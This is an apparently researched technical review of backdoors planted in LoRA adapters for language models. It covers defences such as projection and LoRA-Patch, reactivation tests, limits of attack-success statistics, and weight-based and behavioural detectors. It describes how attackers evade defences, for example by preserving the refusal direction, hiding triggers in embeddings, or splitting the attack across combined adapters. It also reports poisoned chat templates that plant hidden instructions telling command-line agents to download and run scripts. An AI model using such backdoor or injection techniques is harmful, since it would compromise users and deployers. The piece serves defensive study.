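LoRA-Patch was the only defence that substantially lowered the attack success rate, and it took about 15 seconds to prepare. However, triggered requests still succeeded between 39% and 50% of the time.

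The baselines' failure is harder to interpret. Fine-tuning a model on mathematics can itself make it less likely to refuse harmful requests, so some of the triggered requests might have succeeded without the trigger. Removing the backdoor wouldn't prevent those successes, but a general push towards refusal would. Testing the same requests without the trigger would show how much of the ASR comes from the backdoor.

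The method did worse on adapters for CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. The average ASR fell from 73.5% to 42.0% on Llama 3, but only from 75.4% to 60.4% on Llama 3.1 and from 78.6% to 71.1% on Mistral. On Mistral, the patch stopped fewer than one in ten of the attacks that succeeded without it, although Huo and colleagues say these results show that the method works across tasks.

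Stronger steering lowers the ASR further but also reduces accuracy. On Llama 3 with a single-word trigger, raising α_b to 1.3 and α_o to 0.8 brought the ASR from 22.2% to 10.1% and accuracy from 72.3% to 66.3%. The choice of layers matters even more. Steering the first eight layers, or all 32, raised the ASR to 100% and reduced accuracy to 0%. The model was probably producing nonsense, which a test that checks for refusals would count as a successful attack.

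### What LoRA-Patch takes for granted

LoRA-Patch doesn't require the trigger, but it does need harmful and harmless prompts and a trusted base model whose internal signals the defender can read. The main experiments took 200 harmless prompts from the adapter's own task. Replacing them with general instructions from Alpaca lowered the ASR on Llama 3 for all five attacks and kept accuracy about the same, so the prompts don't have to come from that task.

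The assumption that the backdoor produces harmful compliance is more restrictive. If the backdoor instead makes a model refuse ordinary questions, pushing the model towards refusal might make the problem worse.

An attacker who knows about the method can also train the adapter to keep the base model's refusal direction. When Huo and colleagues simulated this, the ASR after patching rose from 21.2% to 60.6% for the single-word trigger. Across the five attacks, the patch lowered the ASR by only about a fifth on average, compared with more than half against ordinary attackers. Accuracy on mathematics stayed high, so the attacker gave up little accuracy.

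Fu and Gao report an ASR of 0% for LoRA-Patch on 240 queries and 0.1% on 1,000, which looks far better than the original results. But they tested a version that edits the weights instead of steering the model while it runs:

B' = (I − uuᵀ)B + λccᵀB.

Here u is the backdoor's direction, c is now the main direction of the adapter's output on clean prompts, and λ sets how much to strengthen c. The first term is the projection that had already brought the ASR to 0% on its own, so we can learn little about steering from this result. For the same reason, we can learn little from their finding that this version's backdoor quickly returns after retraining on a few poisoned examples. Their backdoors also produced a fixed command, whereas those in the original tests had to make the model comply with many different harmful requests. It is still unknown whether projection can remove that kind of backdoor,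 which has no single reply to suppress.

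## Does a low attack success rate show that the backdoor is gone?

An attack success rate (ASR) of 0% shows only that the tested trigger didn't produce the tested behaviour. If "blue teapot" no longer makes the cooking assistant quack, the assistant might still quack at "the teapot is blue", or insult anyone who mentions a red kettle. Further training might also bring the quacking back.

### What the test counts

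Researchers usually plant the backdoor themselves, so they know which trigger to test. Fu and Gao test 20 suffixes, including close variants of the trigger, which is broader than most tests. But these suffixes can't cover a second trigger that the attacker chose separately.

The attack success rate (ASR) depends just as much on which behaviour the test counts. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, tried to reproduce an attack that makes models write negatively about Joe Biden. The poisoned models instead wrote positively about him in about 70% of replies, compared with at most 0.5% for similar topics. No reply was negative, so a test that counted only negative replies would have given an ASR of 0%, although the trigger clearly worked. The survey suggests that the model that wrote the poisoned examples, or the one that judged the replies, may have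 caused the reversal.

The numerical precision at which a model runs can also change the attack success rate (ASR). In Fu and Gao's tests on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the ASR before any defence was about five times as high at 4-bit precision as at 16-bit. A defender who plans to compress a model should therefore test the compressed version.

### How much a zero proves

Suppose a backdoor still works on a share p of triggered prompts. The chance that n randomly chosen prompts all fail to set it off is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives a 95% upper limit on p:

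p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a backdoor fails on all 12 triggered prompts in a test, the 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/12), or about 22%. A backdoor that works on one triggered prompt in five could therefore pass this test.

| Prompts tested, with no successes | Highest plausible ASR |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 240 | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

For large tests, dividing 3 by the number of prompts gives nearly the same answer.

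The formula assumes that the prompts are independent. Fu and Gao's 1,000 queries combine 50 instructions with 20 suffixes, so a model that misbehaves on an instruction with one suffix may also do so with others. In the worst case, the 1,000 queries provide no more evidence than 50 independent ones would, and the upper limit is 5.8%. The limit for the exact trigger alone is also 5.8%, because only 50 of the queries contain it. Fu and Gao give an upper limit of 0.38%, using a slightly different formula that treats all 1,000 queries as independent.

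A small remaining ASR can still be dangerous if the attacker can keep trying. If a triggered prompt works 5% of the time and the attempts are independent, at least one of 20 attempts works with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. One success may be enough if the backdoor makes the model write a malicious command.

### Bringing the backdoor back

A model can pass all these tests and still contain traces that make the backdoor easy to restore. To look for such traces, Fu and Gao ran a reactivation test on the Qwen model with 0.5 billion weights. They merged each purified adapter into the base model, added a fresh adapter and trained it on five examples that paired the trigger with the malicious reply. They measured the ASR after each epoch (one pass through the five examples).

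| Starting point | ASR before retraining | After one epoch | After two epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided projection | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Two-sided projection, directions from the weights | 0% | 97.2% | 100% |
| Two-sided projection, directions from suffixes | 0% | 91.7% | 100% |
| Untouched base model | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Adapter trained on 1,000 clean examples | 0% | 0% | 41.7% |

After one epoch, the backdoor worked on every test prompt in the model purified with one-sided projection, but on none in the untouched base model. The attack success rate (ASR) of pruned adapters also returned to between 92% and 100%. The two-sided results come from Fu and Gao's reproduction of Li and Kim's method. With their own version of two-sided projection, tested on 50 prompts over three training runs, the ASR after one epoch was 48.7%, so how quickly the backdoor returns depends on the details of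 the method.

The head start also appears in the training loss, which averaged 0.40 during the first epoch for the model purified with one-sided projection and 2.27 for the base model. If this is the usual loss per token, the purified model typically gave each token of the malicious reply a probability of about 67% (e^(−0.40)), and the base model about 10%.

### Why it comes back so quickly

Fu and Gao's explanation is that one-sided projection edits only B, so A still responds to the trigger.

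Suppose A turns "blue teapot" into the list a = (0, 1), and projection has set the row of B that produces quacks to (0, 0). Training on a poisoned example then adds a term g aᵀ to B, where g is the change in output that would reduce the training loss. If g calls for one more unit of quack, this term adds (0, 1) to the zeroed row, which restores the link from the teapot to the quack that projection had removed. A new adapter starts with random numbers in A, so it has no learned response to the teapot.

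To check this, Fu and Gao measured the first gradient in all 168 adapted matrices. On average, 3.5% of its squared size lay along the removed direction, about 31 times what they would expect for a random direction. They also stress that this part was above zero in every matrix, which is weak evidence because a gradient is almost never exactly zero along any direction.

The argument also assumes that someone continues to train the same adapter, whereas the reactivation test first merges the adapter into the base model, so A and B no longer exist as separate matrices. For the merged model, Fu and Gao offer a different explanation, that the directions that projection did not remove still carry part of the trigger's effect.

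Their experiments support this second explanation well. They repeated two-sided projection for up to six rounds, removing a new direction from each side every time. The trigger's remaining effect fell from 58% of its original size after one round to 12% after six. The attack success rate after one epoch of retraining was 100% for the first two rounds, then 75%, 42%, 8% and finally 0%. In another test, randomly rotating the poisoned B without changing its size eliminated the head start. The head start therefore depends on how much of the trigger's path survives rather than on how large the remaining update is.

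### Filling the gap with clean directions

Removing six of the adapter's eight directions only slows relearning of the backdoor to the base model's pace, and the ASR still reaches 100% after two epochs of retraining. Removing more directions can't help, because removing all eight just leaves the base model. The adapter trained on 1,000 clean examples took longer to learn the backdoor, probably because it had already learned to answer the same kind of request properly.

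Fu and Gao's repair takes some of that resistance from a clean adapter. They remove six directions from both sides of the suspect adapter. They then remove any part of the clean adapter's output that overlaps with what is left of the suspect one, and fill the six free places with the clean adapter's strongest directions.

After one epoch of retraining, the repaired model's attack success rate was 0% on 12 prompts. It rose to 25% after two epochs and 100% after three. In a larger test of 50 prompts over three training runs, the rate after two epochs was 43%. That estimate is more reliable, because three successes in 12 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 57%.

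The repair also again requires a clean reference. The clean adapter it uses had an ASR of 42% in the same 50-prompt test, so the repair was no more resistant than the clean adapter alone. When the clean adapter was trained on only 100 examples, the repaired model's ASR was 81%, compared with 76% for a 100-example clean adapter used alone.

The repaired adapter is also mostly the clean one. The part left from the suspect adapter has a size of 1.28, and the whole repaired update has a size of 9.89, so the suspect part accounts for (1.28 / 9.89)², or under 2%, of the update's squared size. A defender who has a good clean adapter for the task could use that instead. The repair would be worthwhile if the small remainder held a skill that the clean adapter lacked, but Fu and Gao didn't include this repair in their test of a learned reply heading.

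The attack success rate also depends on the trigger. After two epochs, it was 50% for ordinary business phrases and for clauses at the start or in the middle of a prompt. It was 100% for the double negative and for triggers made of two clauses.

### Who needs to worry about reactivation?

The reactivation test is good evidence that projection leaves traces of the backdoor. But whoever runs the test has to supply the trigger and the malicious reply. The untouched base model learns the same backdoor one epoch later than the projected model, so an attacker who can train the model on examples of their choice doesn't need the old traces.

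Someone who runs a purified adapter without training it further can therefore mostly ignore this result. It matters more to a company that keeps training its model on data outsiders can influence, such as customer conversations, because an attacker might need fewer poisoned examples to restore an old backdoor than to plant a new one. It also matters to anyone who publishes a purified adapter, because they can't control what others will train it on.

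Fu and Gao retrained on poisoned examples alone, so the company can't use their test to judge how large the risk is. In practice, an attacker would have to hide a few poisoned examples among hundreds or thousands of clean ones. Lelle found that ten or fewer poisoned examples among 546 clean ones didn't plant a working backdoor. Repeating that experiment with a purified adapter would show whether restoring a backdoor takes fewer poisoned examples than planting one.

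Another useful test would be to retrain purified models on clean examples only, as most people do when they adapt a model. If the backdoor returned, even a developer with safe data would be at risk.

### Whether a defence works on another attack

A defence that passes every test against one backdoor may do little against another. The survey tested several defences on attacks they weren't designed for, using Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 4 billion weights. In one attack, a long sentence in the style of Shakespeare made a model comply with harmful requests. The attackers planted this backdoor by training a LoRA adapter on 440 examples, 20 of which contained the trigger.

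One of the defences, Antidote, deletes the weights that seem most important for harmful replies. Another, Safe LoRA, compares a base model with its safety-trained chat version, then projects about half of the adapter's layers onto the directions that separate the two. The table gives the attack success rate before and after each defence.

| Model | Antidote | Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, base | 64% → 98% | 74% → 62% |
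| Llama 3B, chat version | 84% → 44% | 80% → 70% |
| Qwen 4B, base | 70% → 70% | 62% → 36% |
| Qwen 4B, chat version | 4% → 6% | 8% → 0% |

The table omits the Llama model with 1 billion weights. That model complied with at least 96% of the harmful requests even without the trigger, so its high ASR is almost no evidence about the backdoor.

Antidote helped only the Llama chat model. On the Llama base model it raised compliance without the trigger from 4% to 88%, so it damaged the model's ability to refuse instead of removing the backdoor. Safe LoRA was more consistent, but the tests used only 50 prompts, so its reductions on the two Llama models (six and five prompts) could be due to chance.

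The ASR before any defence also varies. In another of the survey's experiments, the same attack on the Qwen chat model had an ASR of 56% instead of 4% or 8%. If an attack rarely worked before the defence, a low ASR afterwards is little evidence that the defence worked.

Safe LoRA did worse against LoRATK, an attack that puts the backdoor in an adapter for the MLPs and merges that adapter with a harmless one for the attention matrices. On the Qwen chat model, Safe LoRA left the ASR at 91% with one kind of trigger and lowered it from 90% to 87% with another. The survey suggests that safety training mainly changes attention, so Safe LoRA's comparison reveals little about the MLPs.

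A third attack, EmbedX, stores its trigger outside the adapter. It changes the embeddings of rare words such as "mn" so that they act as a hidden trigger. Safe LoRA, which doesn't edit the embeddings, left the ASR above 99% in three of six tests, at 51% and 80% in two others, and at 0% in one. An adapter that changes only attention and MLP matrices can't contain this kind of trigger, but a merged model can.

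### Why some defences work only on some backdoors

Which defences work also depends on whether the poisoned examples are labelled correctly. In *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested four defences on backdoors planted with either wrong or correct labels, using three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, three datasets and three kinds of trigger. The table gives their average ASRs for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. Without a defence, most attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

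| Defence | Poisoned examples with wrong labels | Poisoned examples with correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| BEEAR | 17.3% | 90.2% |
| CROW | 15.6% | 90.6% |
| RepGuard | 91.7% | 30.6% |
| DeCE | 59.9% | 63.3% |

BEEAR and CROW, which search for internal disturbances that resemble a trigger, worked fairly well when the labels were wrong and hardly at all when they were correct. RepGuard, which reshapes the model's internal representations, showed the opposite pattern. CROW's results had already varied widely between papers.

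To explain the difference, Zeng, Niu and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal signals into many separate features, only a few of which are active at a time. They measured each feature in a clean and a poisoned model, with and without the trigger. One feature, which they call an interaction feature, had an average strength of 14.1 when the poisoned model received the trigger and at most 0.5 in the other three cases. Another had a strength of 53 when the poisoned model received the trigger and between 26 and 29 in the other three cases. This is a mixed feature, because the model also uses it for ordinary inputs.

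For Gemma 2 on news stories, 27 to 35 of the 60 features that contributed most to each backdoor were interaction features and 9 to 13 were mixed when the poisoned examples had wrong labels. When the labels were correct, 10 to 16 were interaction features and 23 to 26 were mixed.

This makes sense because a wrong label forces the model to learn a separate signal for the trigger, whereas a correct label lets it attach the trigger to features it already uses, such as those for praise. With correct labels, BEEAR and CROW have no sharp, separate disturbance to find. The same difficulty arises with the toy adapter in which cooking and the teapot both produce a mixture of recipes and quacks.

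The explanation is plausible, but four defences are too few to establish it, and they differ in many other ways. The comparison also appears to contain a mistake, because the undefended figures for Llama on the news and review datasets match those printed for Gemma elsewhere in the paper. This doesn't affect the contrast between the two columns above.

Zeng, Niu and colleagues also tested their explanation by resetting suspicious features to their values in the clean base model as the poisoned model ran. On Llama, this lowered the average ASR to under 10% for both kinds of backdoor. But they chose the settings that gave the lowest ASR without much loss of accuracy, which a defender without the trigger couldn't do. Like LoRA-Patch, the method leaves the weights unchanged.

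### Attackers who know the defence

Most published ASRs come from attackers who don't account for the defence, and results against better-informed attackers are mixed. LoRA-Patch and BEEAR were both much less effective against them. According to the survey, EmbedX reported that after BEEAR was applied, a simple version of its attack still had an ASR of 44.5%, and a version built to be harder to detect had an ASR of 82%.

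Other defences performed better. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* reports that its method removed the backdoor completely whenever the attacker's version worked at all, but the defender had to lower the angle at which the method treats a direction as suspicious from 50 to 20 degrees. The paper argues that a defender can always do this without the trigger, by choosing the lowest angle that preserves the model's performance.

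ProtoPurify also remained effective against an attacker who didn't have the defender's prototype. Chen and colleagues treat a leaked prototype as a separate and more dangerous case. Prototypes are harder to keep secret if one provider uses the same ones to repair many customers' models.

Except in the case of EmbedX, the developers of each defence also designed the attack on it. They know its weak points, but they have less reason than a real attacker to keep looking for a stronger attack. A good result against their own attack is therefore encouraging but can't prove that the backdoor is gone.

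### The size of the models

Most of the evidence on purifying language models comes from models with 0.5 to 13 billion weights. Fu and Gao ran static tests on models with up to 7 billion weights, but ran most of their reactivation tests at 0.5 billion. One-sided projection also failed the reactivation test at 1.5 and 3 billion, where the attack success rate returned to 100% after one epoch.

Removing six directions from both sides gave less consistent results. It kept the backdoor from returning after one epoch on the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model, but not on the 1.8-billion-weight InternLM2.5, where the ASR was again 100%. Fu and Gao suggest that this is because InternLM packs several attention matrices into one, so the adapter has to fit their updates into the same eight directions. A defence that works on one model may therefore fail on another of similar size if its layers are arranged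 differently.

These experiments don't show how well the defences work on the largest open models of 2026. Many of those models divide their MLPs into "experts" and use only a few for each token, so a trigger may reach different weights than it does in the models tested here.

Larger models may also learn backdoors that small ones can't. The survey reports an attempt to reproduce TUBA, an attack in which poisoned examples in one or two languages planted a backdoor that also worked in others. In the original experiments, on BLOOM with 7 billion weights and on GPT-4o, ASRs were generally above 90% in languages without poisoned examples. On the survey's models, with 1 to 4 billion weights, the ASR in such languages was 0% in all 24 combinations. A defender who tested a large model only in English could therefore miss a backdoor that still works in French.

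## Which defences can a user, a company or a model hub actually run?

Most defenders lack something the more successful defences require. Someone who downloads the cooking assistant's adapter can usually get an authentic copy of the base model but has none of the cooking data. A company that trains its own adapter has the data but may not fully trust its base model. A model hub, where people publish and download models, has thousands of adapters and little time to check each one.

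### What each defender has to work with

A person who downloads an adapter can read its weights, knows its stated task and can try any prompt on it. Lelle adds that they may have a clean adapter for the same task to compare it with, but only if they trained one or trust someone who did. A good consumer graphics card can run a model with a few billion weights and train an adapter for it, which is enough for projection, CROW or the adapter-only version of Li and Kim's method. Without the trigger, though, the person can't use OSFT or NEEDLE, or measure the attack success rate (ASR) to check whether a repair worked. They also can't use Lethe or Fine-mixing unless they have task data.

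Some users might prefer to send the model to a specialist. Chen and colleagues designed ProtoPurify for such a service, where one provider repairs many customers' models.

A company that tunes a downloaded base model on its own data has clean examples, controls the training and may be able to rent data-centre processors. But it can't be sure the base model is clean, because a matching cryptographic fingerprint only rules out tampering after publication, and the publisher may have released a poisoned model, knowingly or not. RoRA and W2SDefense suit this company, but projection, ProtoPurify and Lethe don't, because they need clean base weights.

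The company can also scan the base model before training. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) describes a scanner that builds on Bullwinkel and Severi's work on memorised poison. It needs the model's files but no extra training, and it returns a ranked list of possible triggers. If the real trigger is on the list, the company can use OSFT. The scanner works best on backdoors with a fixed output, so a clean scan is weaker evidence that the model has no backdoor that slants its opinions.

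A company may tune a model on examples it bought or collected from customers. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), in *Trained to betray*, warn that poisoned datasets can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. If the company trusts its base model, it needs to purify the finished adapter only when it can't find the poisoned examples and retrain without them.

A few poisoned examples may be enough to plant a backdoor. Lelle needed about 25 for a reliable backdoor in a model with 1.5 billion weights, but measured an attack success rate (ASR) of 58% after only five in a version with 7 billion. Lowering the LoRA rank gives partial protection. With 25 poisoned examples, the smaller model's ASR was 100% at ranks 16 and 32 but 53% at rank 8, with almost the same accuracy on ordinary prompts. A backdoor that works half the time is still dangerous, so lowering the rank can't replace searching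 the training data for poisoned examples.

A hub has every adapter's weights and may have enough computing power to train a detector, or to build ProtoPurify's pool of practice backdoors for each popular base model. But it doesn't know the triggers and rarely has the training data. Speed also matters, because a large public hub like Hugging Face hosts hundreds of thousands of LoRA adapters, according to Lelle. Processing 10,000 adapters on one machine takes 14 hours at five seconds each, and 35 to 69 days at five to ten minutes each.

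The table compares the main methods. "Any" means the method doesn't need a clean base model. The times come from different models and hardware, so they are only a rough guide.

| Method | What the defender must supply | Setting | Work per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoRA | Clean task data | Poisoned base | One LoRA training run |
| W2SDefense | Clean task data, a small clean teacher | Poisoned base | Training the teacher, then one LoRA run |
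| DUP | Clean task data, some prompts that contain the trigger | Any, classifiers only | Filtering prompts, then one LoRA run |
| OSFT | The trigger, clean prompts with answers | Any | One fine-tuning run |
| SANDE | At least the start of the attacker's response, clean prompts with answers | Any | A search for a stand-in trigger, then fine-tuning |
| BEEAR | Examples of the unwanted behaviour, clean prompts with answers | Any | About six minutes |
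| CROW | 100 clean examples | Any | Under four minutes |
| Li and Kim's practice backdoors | Clean examples, the general kind of misbehaviour | Any with full access, otherwise a poisoned adapter | 12 training runs, then fine-tuning |
| NEEDLE | The trigger, harmful requests with both kinds of reply | Any | Measuring and editing layer by layer |
| Fine-mixing | A trusted base, some clean task data | Poisoned adapter or data | Averaging weights, then fine-tuning |
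| Lethe | A trusted base, about 10% of the training data in clean form | Poisoned adapter or data | About half an hour |
| ProtoPurify | A trusted base, a pool of practice backdoors | Poisoned adapter or data | Five to ten minutes once the pool exists |
| Projection | A trusted base, 12 clean instructions | Poisoned adapter or data | Under five seconds for a small model |
| LoRA-Patch | A trusted base, harmful and harmless prompts | Poisoned adapter or data, harmful compliance only | About 15 seconds, plus a correction at every use |

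### Why not purify every adapter?

Projection is quick enough for a hub to run on every upload. Fu and Gao tested it on a clean adapter they had trained to answer with short commands. The adapter's replies averaged 56 characters before projection and 119 after, compared with 141 for the base model alone, so it lost about three-quarters of the brevity it had learned.

Projection removes a strong direction from any adapter, clean or poisoned. Here it removed 41% of B's squared size, which Fu and Gao call its energy.

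Perplexity, a common measure of quality, would have hidden the damage. It measures how improbable a reference text is under the model, and lower is usually better. After projection, the adapter's perplexity on general, wordy replies fell from 75.5 to 40.7 because the model had partly lost its training to be brief.

The same kind of edit can improve a poisoned adapter's ordinary behaviour. In another of Fu and Gao's tests, projection raised the share of replies with a required three-part structure from 50% to 92%. But because projection can harm clean adapters, the defender needs some reason to suspect an adapter before editing it. ProtoPurify does less harm to clean models, but a hub that applied it to every adapter would still make thousands of harmless ones slightly worse.

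### Detectors that read the weights

Some detectors examine an adapter's weights without running the model, so they need neither the trigger nor test prompts. Their developers train them on labelled collections of clean and deliberately poisoned adapters.

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, calculate five numbers for each of the four attention matrices in one layer:

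- the largest singular value
- the overall size of the update
- the largest singular value's share of the total
- the entropy of all the shares, which is high when the strength is spread evenly
- the kurtosis of the entries, which is high when a few are extreme

They expect a backdoor to concentrate the update in a few directions, because it is a simple link between a trigger and a response. If an adapter has singular values 3 and 1, the largest has a share of 3/4, and the entropy is

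−(0.75 ln 0.75 + 0.25 ln 0.25) ≈ 0.56.

If the singular values are 2 and 2, the share is 1/2 and the entropy is about 0.69. Logistic regression, a simple statistical model, turns the resulting 20 numbers into a probability that the adapter is poisoned.

For each of three model families, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained the detector on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters. The detector then correctly classified 50 new clean adapters and 50 new poisoned ones. But the poisoned adapters in both sets came from the same two kinds of attack, with the triggers "cf" and "Important update:", so the test doesn't show whether the detector recognises an unfamiliar attack. With only 50 clean test adapters per family, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 5.8%.

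Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) detect poisoned adapters with *PEFTGuard*, a neural network that takes as input an adapter's full updates to the query and value matrices, two of the four in each attention module. To train and test it, they built PADBench, a public collection of 13,300 clean and poisoned adapters. They report 99% accuracy on adapters for classification and 100% on adapters for text generation.

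PEFTGuard's input is huge. For a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights, it contains

2 matrices × 32 layers × 4096 × 4096 ≈ 1.07 billion

numbers per adapter, or about 4 gigabytes.

Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026), in *Z-PEFT*, compress this information while keeping track of where it came from. They divide the updates by attention head and describe each head's part with 16 numbers, including its eight largest singular values, their entropy and their concentration. They do this for the query update, the value update and the sum of the two. For the same Llama 2 model, this gives

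32 layers × 32 heads × 3 updates × 16 = 49,152

numbers, which again go into logistic regression.

The table compares the three detectors on PADBench, where each was trained on three of four attacks and tested on the fourth. It gives the average AUROC, which is the chance that a detector scores a random poisoned adapter above a random clean one. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Detector | Accuracy on familiar attacks | AUROC on unfamiliar attacks | Training time |
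|---|---|---|---|
| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues | 100% | 0.468 | 1.5 minutes |
| PEFTGuard | 99% to 100% | 0.840 | Stopped after 24 hours |
| Z-PEFT | 97.9% | 0.943 | 31 minutes |

The comparison puts both older detectors at a disadvantage. Pitzalis and colleagues tested a version of Puertolas Merenciano's detector that uses five numbers per adapter instead of 20. They also set a time limit that stopped PEFTGuard's training before it had finished three passes through the data. The limit probably hurt its results, because PEFTGuard recognised a fixed-sentence attack better after training on one other attack (0.965) than on three (0.802). But a hub has to pay for training too, so Z-PEFT's low cost is still a real advantage.

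Z-PEFT can also fail on unfamiliar attacks and adapter types. In a broader test, its AUROC was only 0.635 on one such attack against a chat model. When the training set contained no adapters made with AdaLoRA, a LoRA variant that adjusts the rank during training, its AUROC on those adapters was 0.263, meaning it usually scored clean adapters higher than poisoned ones.

A hub wouldn't quite get the 97.9% accuracy either, because Pitzalis and colleagues set the alarm threshold using the true number of poisoned adapters in the test set, which a hub wouldn't know. This threshold makes the number of false alarms equal to the number of missed poisoned adapters. If half the test adapters were poisoned, 97.9% accuracy would mean a false-alarm rate of about 2%.

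All three detectors examine only attention matrices, although Li and Kim and Lelle both found that the backdoors they studied were mainly in the MLPs. Training usually changes both, so a poisoned adapter may still leave signs in its attention matrices. But an attacker can combine a poisoned MLP adapter with attention updates from a harmless one, as LoRATK does, and the detectors would then examine only the harmless part.

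### Detectors that test behaviour

Lelle built two backdoor detectors for prompt-injection classifiers, one of which runs the adapter instead of reading its weights. It puts many phrases in front of injections and checks how often each phrase makes the model label them "benign". One statistic detects backdoors that respond to only a few phrases, and another detects those that respond to many.

The detector made no errors on a set of 34 adapters when the test phrases included words close to the trigger. When they didn't, it found 83% to 87% of the poisoned adapters with no false alarms. It also worked without adjustment on a larger Qwen model and a small Llama model. However, it relies on knowing which output is wrong, which is much easier for a classifier with two labels than for a cooking assistant.

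Choosing which phrases to test is also difficult. The model with the trigger "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" responded to almost any phrase that mentioned an RFC, a type of internet standard, but rarely to references to other standards in the same format. A defender who tested only those other references could easily miss the backdoor.

Lelle's weight-based detector was less portable. It separated clean from poisoned adapters perfectly for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, but its AUROC fell to 0.65 for the 7-billion-parameter version. The alarm threshold also depended on the adapter's rank. With the threshold set at rank 16, the detector caught no poisoned adapters at rank 8 and flagged every clean adapter at rank 32. A hub can read the rank from the file that comes with the adapter, so it could set a separate threshold for each rank.

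### Why most alarms may be false

Suppose a hub has 10,000 adapters, of which 10 are poisoned. Its detector catches 95% of the poisoned ones and wrongly flags 2% of the clean ones. The expected number of alarms is

0.95 × 10 + 0.02 × 9,990 = 9.5 + 199.8 ≈ 209.

Only about 4.5% of the flagged adapters are poisoned. If the hub purified every flagged adapter, it would alter about 200 harmless ones to repair nine or ten poisoned ones.

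A second, independent detector with the same error rates would reduce the list to about nine poisoned adapters and four clean ones. Two detectors that use the same singular values are likely to misclassify the same adapters, so it would be better to follow a weight-based detector with a behavioural one. CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) also proposes a two-stage approach to finding backdoored models before deployment.

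If the hub used a single detector, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% for half of the flagged adapters to actually be poisoned. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low, the detector's developers would have to test it on about 3,000 clean adapters without a false alarm. Those adapters would also have to resemble the ones on the hub, which vary more than those in a research collection.

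For a person choosing one adapter, the same alarm raises the chance that it is poisoned from 0.1% to 4.5%, and they may lose nothing by picking another. But a hub that deleted every flagged adapter would punish about 200 honest developers, so it should investigate first.

### Changes after the check

An adapter can pass a check and still become dangerous when someone combines it with another. If a user adds two adapters to a base model at full strength, the new weights are

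W' = W0 + s₁B₁A₁ + s₂B₂A₂.

Any backdoor in either adapter keeps its full strength when the two are combined. Averaging two complete models would halve it. This fits earlier research, cited by Sun and colleagues, which found that backdoors spread easily through combined adapters but often weaken when whole models are merged.

Two adapters could also be harmless separately and dangerous together. Suppose the base model scores an ordinary ending 2 points above "quack", and each adapter adds 1.5 points to "quack" when the prompt contains "blue teapot". The reply ends normally with either adapter alone, but the two together add 3 points, so the model ends with "quack". A hub that tests adapters one at a time would miss this, and it can't test every pair, since 10,000 adapters form about 50 million pairs.

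Quantisation, or storing weights at lower precision, may also change a backdoor's strength, but the evidence is mixed. On a Qwen model, Fu and Gao found an attack success rate of 34.2% at 4 bits and 6.7% at 16 bits, but the comparison is shaky. Elsewhere in the paper, they pair the 34.2% with a result that their main table lists under 16 bits. They may also have trained a separate adapter for each precision, in which case the difference could come from training rather than quantisation.

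Li and Kim saw the opposite effect on Llama 2. Testing therefore makes most sense after both merging and compression, on the exact model people will use.

### Malicious models on a public hub

Planting a backdoor in an adapter is easy, as Lelle's 25 examples show. But the attacks found on public hubs may not involve the weights at all. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face in November 2026. The scan found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads between them. The title's "victims" is too strong, because one person may have downloaded a model several times.

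The attackers used the chat template, a small program in the model file that arranges a conversation into the text the model reads. In one group of models, a phrase in the user's message made the template add a hidden instruction for any agent with access to the computer's command line to download and run a script. To the user, this would look just like a backdoor, with a trigger and a target behaviour, but the weights could be clean.

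In the other group, the attacker hid a program for controlling Windows computers at the end of the model file, in a part that the software loading the model never reads. The attacker later changed the template so that the model began its replies with a command for the user to run. The command would unpack and start the hidden program.

Purifying the weights would not remove the altered template or the hidden program. Düzgün's tool removes both by rebuilding the file and leaves the weights unchanged. A user should therefore check the whole download, and record a fingerprint of the version they checked in case the publisher changes it later.

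One researcher ran this scan to look for altered templates and hidden data, not backdoors in weights, so we can't use it to estimate how common weight backdoors are. Those would be much harder to find, because nobody can read a weight matrix the way an analyst reads a template.

### What else can a defender do?

Refusing a suspect adapter is usually the best choice if a similar one is available from a more trustworthy source. It takes no computing power, and there is no repair to verify. But it means losing the adapter's skill, which may be hard to replace.

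Checking where a model came from helps less with adapters than with base models, because a matching fingerprint doesn't show who trained an adapter or on what data. A company that trains its own adapters can record both.

Retraining can also be quick. For the smallest Qwen model, Fu and Gao trained a new adapter in 69 seconds on 100 clean examples and in about nine minutes on 1,000. Projection takes under five seconds, but the few minutes it saves hardly justify the risk that it fails. Larger models take longer to train, and the developer still needs examples that cover the task.

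Purification becomes more attractive if the defender has no task data and can't find another adapter with the skill. Projection is a reasonable first attempt because it is quick and the defender can keep the original file. If the defender has some clean task data, there is good evidence for Fine-mixing. When Sun and colleagues tested it on a backdoor planted through an adapter, it lowered the ASR from 100% to 7.2% while accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed at 96%. It outperformed the two training methods they compared it with.

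Whichever defence they choose, defenders can also limit the harm by restricting what the model may do. A cooking assistant doesn't need command-line access, and without it can't run a malicious command, whether the instruction comes from the weights or the template. A coding agent does need some access, but it can work in an isolated environment and ask a person before running anything it has downloaded.

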